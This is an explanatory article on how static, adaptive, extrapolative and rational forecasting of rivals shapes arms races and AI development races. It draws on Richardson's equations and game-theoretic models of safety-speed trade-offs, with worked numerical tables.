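# AI races when rivals judge each other by recent signals: adaptive and rational expectations compared

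## What are rational and adaptive expectations in a race?

In the study of arms and technology, a race is a contest in which each rival spends to get ahead of the other, or to avoid falling behind, and decides how much to spend based on what it thinks the other is doing. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear missiles after the Second. Companies race for patents. AI developers, and the governments behind some of them, now race to build the most capable AI systems.

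In all of these contests, rivals invest before they can compare results. A government orders missiles that will reach their silos years later. An AI developer pays for chips and data centres before it can know which systems its competitors will have when its own is ready. Rivals also hide much of what they have, so each side acts on a forecast of the other's capability, which may mean missiles on launchers or the performance of its best AI system. Each side bases this forecast on a stream of signals, which are observations that bear on the rival's capability, such as a test launch, a satellite photograph or the release of a model.

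Old information can change the course of a race even when nobody misreads it. In Lewis Fry Richardson's standard mathematical model of arms races, each side's rate of arming depends on the arms the other side holds. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a delay to each side's reaction. Past certain critical delays, the balance between the two sides can give way to arms levels that rise and fall in cycles. Richardson's equations leave out forecasting, but a side that knows its information is old can try to work out what has happened since. Economists have argued for decades about how people do that, and the terms "adaptive" and "rational" expectations come from their debate.

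### Four rules for forecasting a rival

Let x(t) be the rival's capability as the forecaster observes it in year t, and let E(t+1) be the forecaster's prediction of x(t+1), made at the end of year t.

The simplest rule is the static expectation, the belief that the rival will do next year what it did last year:

E(t+1) = x(t)

An adaptive expectation starts from the old forecast and corrects it by a fixed fraction of the last error:

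E(t+1) = E(t) + λ[x(t) − E(t)]

The gain, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 gives the static rule. Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly shows that the forecast is a weighted average of all past observations. From the most recent year backwards, the weights are λ, λ(1 − λ), λ(1 − λ)² and so on, so older observations count for less.

An extrapolative expectation projects the rival's latest change forward:

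E(t+1) = x(t) + θ[x(t) − x(t−1)]

With θ = 1, the forecaster expects the last change to repeat in full. A negative θ means it expects part of that change to reverse.

A rational expectation is a forecast that uses all available information and the correct model of the situation, so that its errors are not systematic:

E(t+1) = the mean of x(t+1), given everything the forecaster can know at t

The word "rational" in "rational expectations" is misleading. *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (2025) distinguishes such expectations from rationality in the economist's ordinary sense, which means only that people pursue some goal as well as they can. A government can be perfectly consistent in pursuing its goals and still use a crude rule to forecast what its rival will do. The economist Herbert Simon's term "model-consistent" is more exact.

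An invented example shows how the rules differ. A rival has 10 units of capability in years 1 and 2. Its budget law funds 4 more units in each of years 3, 4 and 5 and none after that, and a treaty requires it to scrap 6 units in year 8. By chance, its factories deliver 2 units more than planned in year 4 and 2 fewer in year 5. All four forecasters know the previous year's capability exactly, and the rational one has also read the budget law and the treaty. The adaptive forecaster uses λ = 0.5 and starts from a correct forecast of 10, and the extrapolative one uses θ = 1.

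| Year | Actual capability | Static | Adaptive | Extrapolative | Rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 22 | 20 | 16 | 26 | 24 |
| 6 | 22 | 22 | 19 | 24 | 22 |
| 7 | 22 | 22 | 20.5 | 22 | 22 |
| 8 | 16 | 22 | 21.3 | 22 | 16 |
| 9 | 16 | 16 | 18.6 | 10 | 16 |

The adaptive forecaster underestimates the rival for five years in a row, then overestimates it once the rival disarms. Backward-looking beliefs therefore do not always exaggerate a rival, and whether they push a race too far depends on the forecasting rule and the rival's path. Extrapolation predicts well while growth is steady but badly at turning points. In year 5 it overestimates the rival by 4 units because it treats a lucky year as the start of a trend.

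The rational forecaster also makes errors, of 2 units in year 4 and 2 in the opposite direction in year 5. These errors are consistent with rational expectations because the forecaster could not have predicted them from anything it knew beforehand. Its advantage comes from the documents it has read. If the rival had kept the budget law secret, a rational forecaster would also have missed the build-up in year 3.

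The rational rule is harder to apply when the rival is also forecasting. *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961) introduced rational expectations with a farm market in which growers must decide how much to produce before they know the price. If they all expect a high price, they produce a lot and the price comes out low. The rational forecast is the only one that is correct on average when growers act on it. In Muth's simplest case, where weather shocks are unpredictable and average out, it equals the market's equilibrium price.

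In a race, each side invests more when it expects its rival to invest more. Suppose that two identical sides each buy 10 units of capability a year, plus half a unit for every unit they expect the other to buy. That half is the reaction strength, b, which is how much more a side invests for each extra unit it expects from its rival. If both sides expect 12, both buy 16, and if both expect 16, both buy 18, so both forecasts are too low. Only a forecast of 20 proves correct, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. For any b below 1, the correct forecast is c/(1 − b), where c is what a side would buy if it expected its rival to buy nothing.

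### Where the rules came from

The static rule belongs to the "cobweb" theory of the 1930s, in which farmers expect last season's price to hold. A high price leads them to raise too many pigs, the glut pushes the price down, the farmers cut back, and the price climbs again. Poitras (2023), in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*, describes how economists revised the theory. Richard Goodwin tried extrapolation in 1947. Phillip Cagan used the adaptive rule, which corrects expectations gradually, to study hyperinflation in 1956, and Nerlove (1958), in *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena*, applied it to farm supply. The adaptive rule made the model's cycles milder but did not rule them out. Nerlove's estimates for 1909 to 1932 implied stable markets for cotton and corn and an unstable one for wheat.

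The objection to all of these rules is that a forecaster who follows them fails to notice its own mistakes. Edwin Mills complained in 1961, as Poitras recounts, that an otherwise sensible decision-maker would not keep using a method that experience plainly contradicts. Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott made the same point ten years later, writing that the gap between adaptive forecasts and outcomes would be "persistent, costly to forecasters, and readily correctible" (quoted in Moll 2025, *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*). The adaptive forecasts in the table above have this defect, missing in the same direction five times in a row.

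Muth gave a reason to expect better forecasts. If firms forecast badly, others can profit by speculating, running a rival firm or selling better forecasts, and this opportunity disappears only when the firms' average expectation matches the prediction of the correct theory. Individual mistakes do little harm unless they are strongly correlated, because they cancel in the average. Neither argument carries over easily to a race between two states. Nobody can bet against a defence ministry's estimate of its rival or drive the ministry out of business, and with one forecaster on each side, errors cannot average out. AI developers face more commercial pressure to forecast well, but there are few of them and they watch the same public releases, so they may well err in the same direction.

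The difficulty with the rational rule is explaining how anyone could come to follow it. *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979) points out that Muth gave no method for arriving at rational forecasts except computing them from full knowledge of the market. Competition drives out poor forecasters only if better forecasts are worth what they cost. Moll gives the example of a home buyer who wants to predict interest rates. Under rational expectations in a modern economic model, the buyer would have to forecast how wealth will be spread across every household in the economy. A race has fewer participants, but each needs to know more about its rivals, including their budgets, technical luck, internal politics and beliefs about the forecaster. Muth's hypothesis was that people's forecasts, taken together, come out as if they had done these calculations, not that they actually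 do them.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a forecaster's expectations are adaptive or rational. Muth noted that reported expectations usually understate how much things change. Adaptive forecasters can produce this pattern, but so can rational ones, because they cannot foresee surprises and their forecasts therefore vary less than the outcomes. For example, if half of the variance in a rival's growth is foreseeable and half is surprise, regressing rational forecasts on outcomes gives a slope of one half. A better test is whether information available at the time could have predicted the forecast errors.

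Arms race researchers took up these ideas after economists did. Aboughoushe's 1992 dissertation, *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*, lists adaptive, extrapolative and rational expectations together as one of several approaches tried since the late 1960s to get beyond Richardson's model. Aboughoushe concludes that none of the approaches had achieved much by itself.

### When the adaptive rule is the best forecast

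The complaint that adaptive forecasters ignore their own errors applies only when those errors contain a pattern, and sometimes they don't. Milton Friedman used the adaptive rule in the 1950s to describe how consumers judge their lasting income, and defended it only as plausible. In 1960 Muth worked out conditions under which Friedman's rule would be the best possible one. *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, part of QuantEcon's online economics course, reconstructs his answer. The true quantity moves up or down each year by a random amount with no trend, and the observer sees it through noise that is independent from year to year. Under these conditions the adaptive rule, with the right gain, gives the best linear forecast at any horizon. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, shows that this result follows as a special case from a thesis that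 the statistician Herman Wold had already published in 1938.

The right gain depends only on q, the ratio of the drift's variance to the noise's variance. To find it, measure every variance in units of the noise variance. Before a new signal arrives, the forecaster is uncertain about the rival's true capability, with some variance P. The best weight to give the signal is λ = P/(P + 1), so a less certain forecaster should let the signal move it further. Once the forecaster has taken the signal in, the variance shrinks to P/(P + 1), which is λ again. Over the following year the drift adds q. When the uncertainty has settled into a steady rhythm it must return to where it began, so P = λ + q. Putting this into the formula for λ gives λ² + qλ − q = 0, and the positive solution is

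λ = [−q + √(q² + 4q)]/2

The best gain is 0.62 at q = 1, where the rival's capability moves about as much in a year as the signals err. It is 0.27 at q = 0.1 and 0.92 at q = 10. As the noise vanishes, the gain approaches 1 and the static rule becomes rational, because the rival's capability is then a random walk observed without error. Econlib, an online economics library, defines a random walk as a series whose current value gives the best possible prediction of its future values.

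Revising an estimate slowly can make it much more accurate. In QuantEcon's worked case, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 and the yearly drift a standard deviation of 1, so q is 0.04 and the best gain is 0.18. The typical error about the true value is then about 2.4, against 5.1 for someone who believes the latest signal. An intelligence agency that gets blurred photographs of a slowly changing arsenal should therefore revise its estimate slowly, though its caution could look like stubbornness to an outsider who sees only the latest picture.

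The rule fails when the world departs from this description, for example when the rival follows a trend. If the rival grows by g units every year, the adaptive forecast ends up trailing it by g/λ and stays there. With yearly growth of 4 and a gain of 0.5, the forecast settles at 8 units too low. If the trend reverses, the forecast ends up too high. QuantEcon's *Monetarist Theory of Price Levels with Adaptive Expectations* models a government that slowly stops printing money, and the public's expected inflation stays above actual inflation throughout the transition.

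In the same model, a sudden stop in money growth has a worse effect, because people act on beliefs that lag behind. With a gain of 0.1, if money growth drops from 0.5 a year to zero, inflation overshoots zero, falling to −0.5 before climbing back. People who lower their expectations want to hold more money, which pushes prices down further. Inflation does not overshoot under rational expectations. The adaptive rule was designed for quantities that drift without direction, so it is a poor fit for AI capability, which has risen year after year.

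Bias in the signals is harder to remove than noise. Averaging removes noise because the errors cancel, but if every signal puts the rival 5 units too high, the adaptive forecast settles 5 units too high at any gain. The forecaster cannot detect this from its forecast errors. It measures them against later signals with the same bias, so they average out to zero. A military that parades dummy missiles, or a company that publishes only its best test results, exploits this weakness.

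Someone who keeps using the gain suited to a fast-moving rival (q = 1, gain 0.62) against a slow-moving one (q = 0.1) will overreact to noise, and the variance of their errors will be about 52 per cent higher than it need be. Using the slow rival's gain against the fast one raises the variance by about 42 per cent. Muth also showed that where people's forecasts affect the outcome, the right gain depends on how strongly they respond to what they expect. A gain that worked well against one rival may therefore be wrong for another that reacts differently, even if the signals are equally clear.

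### Three ways of racing too hard

People who say a race has gone too far may mean any of three things, and one can be true without the others.

Belief overshoot is an overestimate of the rival's capability. A famous example is the missile gap, the American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Investment overshoot is investment above what the same side would choose if it judged its rival correctly. The reaction strength, b, determines how much investment overshoot a given belief overshoot causes. For example, a side with b = 0.5 that overestimates its rival by 4 units invests 2 units too much. A side whose spending follows domestic politics and ignores the rival has b = 0, so it spends nothing extra even if it greatly overestimates the rival.

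Over-racing means that both sides invest more than would be best for them jointly, and it can happen even when every belief is correct. Suppose that each of the two sides that settled at 20 units values its lead over the other, L, at 20L − L²/2 and pays a²/2 for the a units it buys, and that last year's purchases are obsolete. The best response to a rival that buys r units is then 10 + r/2, which is the reaction rule from before. With correct forecasts both buy 20, neither gets a lead, and each is 200 worse off than if both had bought nothing. Neither stops, because it would fall behind if it stopped alone.

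If one side wrongly expects its rival to buy 24 units when the rival still buys 20, the mistaken side buys 22 and its loss grows from 200 to 204. The rival's loss grows from 200 to 242, though it made no error. Because the mistake adds so little to its own loss, the side that misjudges has little reason to improve its forecasts.

Underestimating each other can leave both sides better off. If each side expects the other to buy only 8 units, each buys 14 and loses 98. Both still invest too much, but if they had correct information, each would buy 20 units and lose twice as much.

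## What do models with rational rivals predict?

The two sides that bought 20 units each in the last example wasted their money but did no other harm. A race to build something dangerous can end much worse, because the rivals face a safety-speed trade-off, a choice between making the technology safer and finishing it sooner. Most models of such races assume that the rivals reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each does the best it can against what the others actually do, as the two sides did in the last example. These races can be dangerous even when the rivals have correct beliefs about each other.

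### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability x between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team.

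Each team values its own working AI at 1, a rival's working AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a disaster at 0. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. A team gains one point by dropping every precaution. If μ is 0.5, that point outweighs any possible advantage in capability. If μ is 4, the most capable team can take full precautions and still beat most teams that take none.

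Suppose first that there are two teams and that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both plan on safety s, and one of them considers giving up a small amount of it, ε. This would raise its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, or ε/2. The gain equals the cost when

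s = μ/(2e)

and the teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, both choose 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, when both would have had 0.5 if they had taken full precautions. This is over-racing with no error of belief on either side.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety becomes s = x/(1 + e), again up to a limit of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. Cutting precautions hurts a team only if it wins, so a team that knows it is weak, and therefore unlikely to win, has less reason to be careful.

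When the teams' capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between them matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the laggard has no reason to overtake it. Suppose e is 0.8 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.5. To overtake it, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.1, and winning at that level is worth less than 0.1. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the laggard doesn't try. When the gap is tiny, the leader takes almost no precautions.

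The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Armstrong and colleagues called this result "the curse of too much information". Whether knowing only one's own capability is worse than knowing both depends on the other parameters. When capabilities are private, the winner can be reckless only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close, and the chance of that falls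 only as 1/μ. Public capabilities are therefore more dangerous than private ones when capability matters a lot, but they can be safer when it matters little and the teams are not bitter enemies.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the case of total ignorance, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That description fits less well now that developers sell powerful systems and can test their rivals' systems against their own.

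Extra competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. With μ = 2 and e = 1, five ignorant teams face a 60 per cent chance of disaster, while two face none. The exception is when capabilities are private and matter a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

### When luck helps decide the winner

In that model the highest score always wins. Real research depends partly on luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck into the model. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score exceeds its rival's by d wins with probability

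1/(1 + exp(−md))

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. A state with a score 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 98 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which line of research will work and rises as the remaining steps become clear, as happened with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists went on publishing their results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. It then spent heavily on the project, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu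 and colleagues attribute the increased secrecy and haste to rising decisiveness. The war would also explain much of this change, so the case fits the model without confirming it.

Noise makes open races safer because it removes the reward for cutting corners. Consider two states that know they are equally capable. In a tied race, giving up a small amount ε of safety raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4. Winning is worth es more than losing, and the cost is again ε/2, so the states settle on

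s = 2/(me)

or on full safety if that is lower. With e = 0.9, they choose 0.11 at m = 20, 0.37 at m = 6 and full safety at m = 2. These are the races that make openness dangerous, and they become safe quickly as luck comes to matter more.

Under private information, risk responds more slowly to noise. The danger comes from weak states that cut corners, and the winner is usually some way ahead, so a little noise hardly changes the outcome and gives neither side much reason to behave differently. Noise also lets weak and reckless states win more often. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was riskier than private information when m was above about 6, and safer when it was below. They also proved that the race is never riskier when states don't know their own capabilities than when each privately knows its own, although they doubt that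 real states know so little.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four cases. In the space race, the rivals were close and could see each other's progress, and after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and its rivals did not race to match it. Most states with the skill to build nuclear weapons have publicly accepted that they are far behind and have not tried. In the 1950s race for intercontinental missiles, the rivals kept their progress secret, and the United States built in a hurry because it believed it was far behind. These cases cannot test the model because they were chosen to illustrate it.

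The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, for example because both states test the technology during the race. Each state then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. If e is 0.9, neither state knows either state's capability, and the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each state's safety is 55 per cent of what it would be if only the winner's precautions counted.

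### Laggards who gamble and firms that race at a loss

States in these models choose their safety once, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, they can also wait. Their knowledge grows randomly over time, and in each period a state can deploy what it has or hold back until it understands the technology better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, it deploys despite the risk, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

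This appears to contradict the finding that close, open races are the most dangerous, but the difference comes from the option to wait. A state that has drawn level has a fair chance of winning later with a safer version, while a state slightly behind may not get a better chance than the one it has now. In the same model, making a technology safer can fail to reduce the overall risk, because states respond by deploying riskier versions than they would have before.

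In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

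The number of companies also matters. Up to a critical number, a company expects to gain from achieving AGI, but beyond it companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Giving every company more resources speeds up the race in either case, but it makes AGI safer below the critical number and more dangerous above it. A company that can credibly promise to slow down may lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave them all better off.

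Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to the decision to deploy. Suppose success is worth 10 to whoever deploys first, deployment ends in catastrophe half the time, and a catastrophe costs both players 100. A player expects −45 from deploying. If it is certain its rival will deploy if it doesn't, it expects −50 from waiting, because it bears the same risk without the chance of the prize. Raising the cost of the catastrophe lowers both figures by the same amount, so deploying remains better by 5.

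That argument depends on what the player believes about its rival. If the rival would also hold back, waiting is worth 0, far better than −45. With these numbers, deploying is the better choice only if the player thinks the rival is more than 90 per cent likely to deploy. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the cost of catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Their players decide before the race begins, while Tan assumes the rival is already racing. If the rival is in fact ready to stop, a false belief that it is not would be enough to cause the disaster.

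### How a few aggressive states can start an arms race

Two governments that both want peace may still arm because each fears the other, even if neither is mistaken. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004), two governments simultaneously decide whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly every government most prefers that neither side arm, but would rather arm than be unarmed against an armed rival. A few would arm whatever the other did. Neither government can tell which kind it faces.

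Suppose that 2 per cent of governments always arm. Each of the others arms once it thinks the chance that its rival will arm has passed some threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 80 per cent. Because 2 per cent always arm, every government with a threshold below 2 per cent will arm too, which brings the share that arms to about 4.5 per cent. Governments with thresholds below 4.5 per cent then arm as well, and the share rises to 7.5 per cent, then 11, then 16. It reaches 100 per cent at the thirteenth step, counting the initial 2 per cent as the first. Each government can work through these steps in advance and arm at once.

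The rivals are all rational, and each correctly believes that its rival is very unlikely to be aggressive but will arm anyway.

The result depends on how the thresholds are spread. If no peaceful government had a threshold below 10 per cent, the 2 per cent that always arm would not lead any others to arm, and the process would stop. Baliga and Sjöström give a precise condition on the spread under which an arms race is the only possible outcome, however rare aggressive governments are. An outsider would find it very hard to check this condition for real governments, because it depends on how nearly aggressive states would react to small risks.

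Talking can prevent an arms race even if neither side can hold the other to its word. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government sends a friendly or a hostile message before it decides whether to arm. The messages are informative even though every government wants an unarmed rival, because some governments choose the hostile one. These are governments of middling toughness, which care most about matching whatever their rival does. The hostile message removes their doubt about what will happen, though it makes the rival more likely to arm. Very tough and very peaceful governments both send the friendly message. If the very tough ones are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost nothing.

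A friendly message may therefore come from the most dangerous kind of government. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Baliga and Sjöström cite this agreement as a friendly message from Hitler, who did not intend to keep his treaties.

### Justified fear or misperception?

In that model, governments decide without seeing each other arm. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, studies what a state should conclude when it sees a rival arm. Some states are greedy and want to expand, and others want only security. A state does not know which kind its rival is, or which kind its rival thinks it is. A state that wants only security may arm out of fear, so a build-up does not prove greed, but it is evidence of greed if greedy states build up more often.

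Take a state that thinks its rival has a 20 per cent chance of being greedy. Suppose that greedy states build up their arms 90 per cent of the time and security-seeking states 30 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a rival that builds is greedy:

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

A build-up therefore more than doubles the suspicion, from 20 to 43 per cent. If the rival does not build, the suspicion falls to 3 per cent. A build-up happens 42 per cent of the time, so the average suspicion afterwards is 0.42 × 43 + 0.58 × 3, or about 20 per cent, the same as at the start. The fear is therefore an unbiased, rational expectation, but it is often unjustified, since more than half of the states that build in this example only want security.

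Restraint can reduce the fear, and Kydd finds that weak states, and states with a lot to lose from an arms race or a war, are especially likely to use it. To reassure a rival, a concession must give up enough military value that a greedy state would be unwilling to make it, but not so much that a state that only wants security could not risk it.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave an older explanation of the same pattern, based on misperception. According to a review of his 1976 book in The Cove, each side overestimates the other's hostility. In his 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis traced the idea of a spiral of misperception partly to Richardson's mathematical theories. Baliga and Sjöström quote his view that spirals happen "partly because the actors do not understand" how spirals work, and answer that rational governments can also fall into them. Stephen Van Evera's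 lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call a spiral "tragic" when it comes from competition for security instead of misperception.

Jervis (1988) argues in *War and Misperception* that states can go to war while seeing each other accurately, and that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war. He and Kydd disagree about how often fear exceeds what the evidence warrants.

A single arms race can hardly settle that. Jervis points out that a state's intentions may remain unknown even after all its records have been opened. A statesman who thinks a rival is probably aggressive may also have judged soundly even if the rival turns out not to be. It takes many cases to tell the two accounts apart. In the example above, if states reason as Kydd describes, 43 per cent of the rivals that arm should turn out to be greedy. If states misperceive as Jervis describes, they will consistently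 overestimate this share.

### What the models take for granted

All of these models assume that rivals start with the same, correct probabilities. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, both states know the range from which capabilities are drawn and how decisive the race is (m). It is hard to see how they could have learned this, because a race for a new technology happens once, so there are no earlier races from which to estimate either.

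An error about decisiveness can greatly change the risk of disaster. With e = 0.9, two equal states that correctly believe m is 3 choose a safety level of 0.74 and have a 26 per cent chance of disaster. If both wrongly believe that m is 6, they choose 0.37, and the chance rises to 63 per cent. They judge each other's capability perfectly, and their only mistake is about how much a small lead is worth. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that excitement about rapid and certain progress could have this effect.

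The assumption of shared beliefs is easier to defend for AI laboratories than for rival states. Laboratories use similar methods and hardware, hire from one another, and can try out one another's products, although they cannot see a competitor's unreleased systems. States can be harder to observe. The Soviet Union, for example, ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps left out. Kydd doubted that rational states would draw different conclusions about a rival from the same public information. He supposed that their beliefs differ because each has its own private intelligence, and noted that psychology might be the real reason.

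To judge a rival accurately with Bayes' rule, a state has to know how often peaceful states build up their arms. Suppose the state in Kydd's situation thinks they do so 10 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent. After a build-up, it will put the chance that its rival is greedy at 69 per cent instead of 43 per cent. It will overestimate its rival's hostility after every build-up, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly. A state can easily underestimate how often peaceful states arm if it does not realise how much its own weapons frighten others, which is the error Jervis described.

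Noisy observation is consistent with these assumptions, because a rational state allows for the noise. The economics paper *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* uses "misperception" to mean this kind of noise, whereas Jervis used the word more broadly for mistaken judgments of all kinds.

The most demanding assumption is that each rival knows the other's strategy. In the open race where the leader is 0.4 ahead and e is 0.8, the leader's equilibrium safety is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.1. The leader just wins, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the leader overestimates its rival and thinks it is only 0.2 ahead, it chooses 0.25, and the chance rises to 75 per cent. If it underestimates its rival and thinks it is 0.6 ahead, it chooses 0.75, the laggard wins with its safety of 0.1, and the chance is 90 per cent. Underestimation saved both sides money in the spending race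 described earlier, but here it raises the risk more than overestimation does, because the less careful side wins. The increase would be smaller if luck also affected who won.

To avoid such mistakes, a laboratory would have to know how much its competitor minds losing and how dangerous the competitor thinks the technology is. Public statements are a poor guide to either. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may call for regulation not only out of concern for the public but also because common rules would relieve the pressure to keep up with their rivals.

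Armstrong and colleagues suggest one way teams could reach the equilibrium without knowing all this. Each team reduces its safety a little, sees the others do the same, and reduces it a little more, until no team gains by going further. Each team is reacting to what its rivals did last, as a forecaster with static expectations would, so its beliefs about them are out of date until the cuts stop.

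## When do backward-looking beliefs make a race overshoot?

In the oldest mathematical model of an arms race, each side reacts only to what it can see the other doing. As Smith (2020) recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to write down the causes of war as equations. He published them in 1919. If x and y are the arms of two countries, then

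dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Each country arms faster the more arms its rival has (k and l) and slower the more it has itself (α and β), because arms are expensive. The grievances g and h push it to arm regardless of how much its rival has.

In Richardson's two equations, each country responds to its rival's present arms as if they would stay at that level, which is a static expectation. Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that countries in this model make no choices.

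A country in Richardson's model stops changing its arms when dx/dt is zero, which happens at

x = g/α + (k/α)y

Here g/α is the level of arms the country would hold against an unarmed rival, and k/α is its reaction strength, b. The race settles if αβ is greater than kl, meaning that the two reaction strengths multiply to less than 1. A country with a reaction strength of 1.2 can therefore have a stable race with one at 0.5. If the product is above 1, arms grow without limit and there is no balance to overshoot.

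Old information is not enough to make such a race overshoot. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, the critical delay beyond which arms levels cycle is 0.87/α for two identical countries with b = 0.8, or about 21 months if α is 0.5 a year. That is a third of the critical delay calculated by Hill, perhaps the first to add a delay to Richardson's equations. But the delay in these equations also applies to each country's reaction to its own arms.

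If a country responds to its own arms at once but sees its rival's arms late, the balance is stable for any delay as long as b is below 1. Suppose both countries have always been within 10 units of the balance. With b = 0.8, each one's target is then within 8 units of it, however old the information is, so the deviations shrink. If both start with nothing, they climb to the balance and never pass it. Overshoot requires something more than late news, probably that people try to make up for the delay by guessing ahead.

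Governments do try to anticipate their rivals' actions. In his 1967 San Francisco speech *Mutual Deterrence*, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara argued that "even realistically potential actions" by one superpower trigger reactions by the other (passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, 2014). A model of such a race needs to use a forecast of the rival's arms where Richardson used their present level.

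### One race under different forecasting rules

Take two identical sides that each invest

x = a + bE

every year, where E is the side's forecast of what its rival will invest that year. The numbers are invented: a = 10 and b = 0.8. Before year 1 neither side has invested anything, and unless it has correct foresight it expects its rival to invest nothing in year 1 either. The adaptive sides use a gain (λ) of 0.5, and the extrapolative ones project either half or all of the rival's latest change (θ = 0.5 or θ = 1).

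| Year | Correct foresight | Adaptive | Static | Extrapolative, θ = 0.5 | Extrapolative, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| 3 | 50 | 17.6 | 24.4 | 32.4 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 50 | 20.8 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 59.0 |
| 5 | 50 | 23.8 | 33.6 | 45.1 | 69.5 |
| 6 | 50 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 48.1 | 74.0 |
| 7 | 50 | 28.7 | 39.5 | 49.7 | 72.8 |
| 8 | 50 | 30.9 | 41.6 | 50.4 | 67.3 |
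| 9 | 50 | 32.8 | 43.3 | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 34.5 | 44.6 | 50.5 | 51.2 |

Sides with correct foresight invest 50 at once, since 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. Even this may be over-racing.

Adaptive sides close a tenth of the remaining distance to 50 each year and never pass it. Their forecast is a weighted average of what the rival has invested so far. If all of those investments were below 50, the average and the reply to it are also below 50. The same argument holds for any gain between 0 and 1, including the static rule. Over the first ten years the adaptive sides invest about 240 units each, against 500 with correct foresight, so their backward-looking beliefs slow the race while investment is rising.

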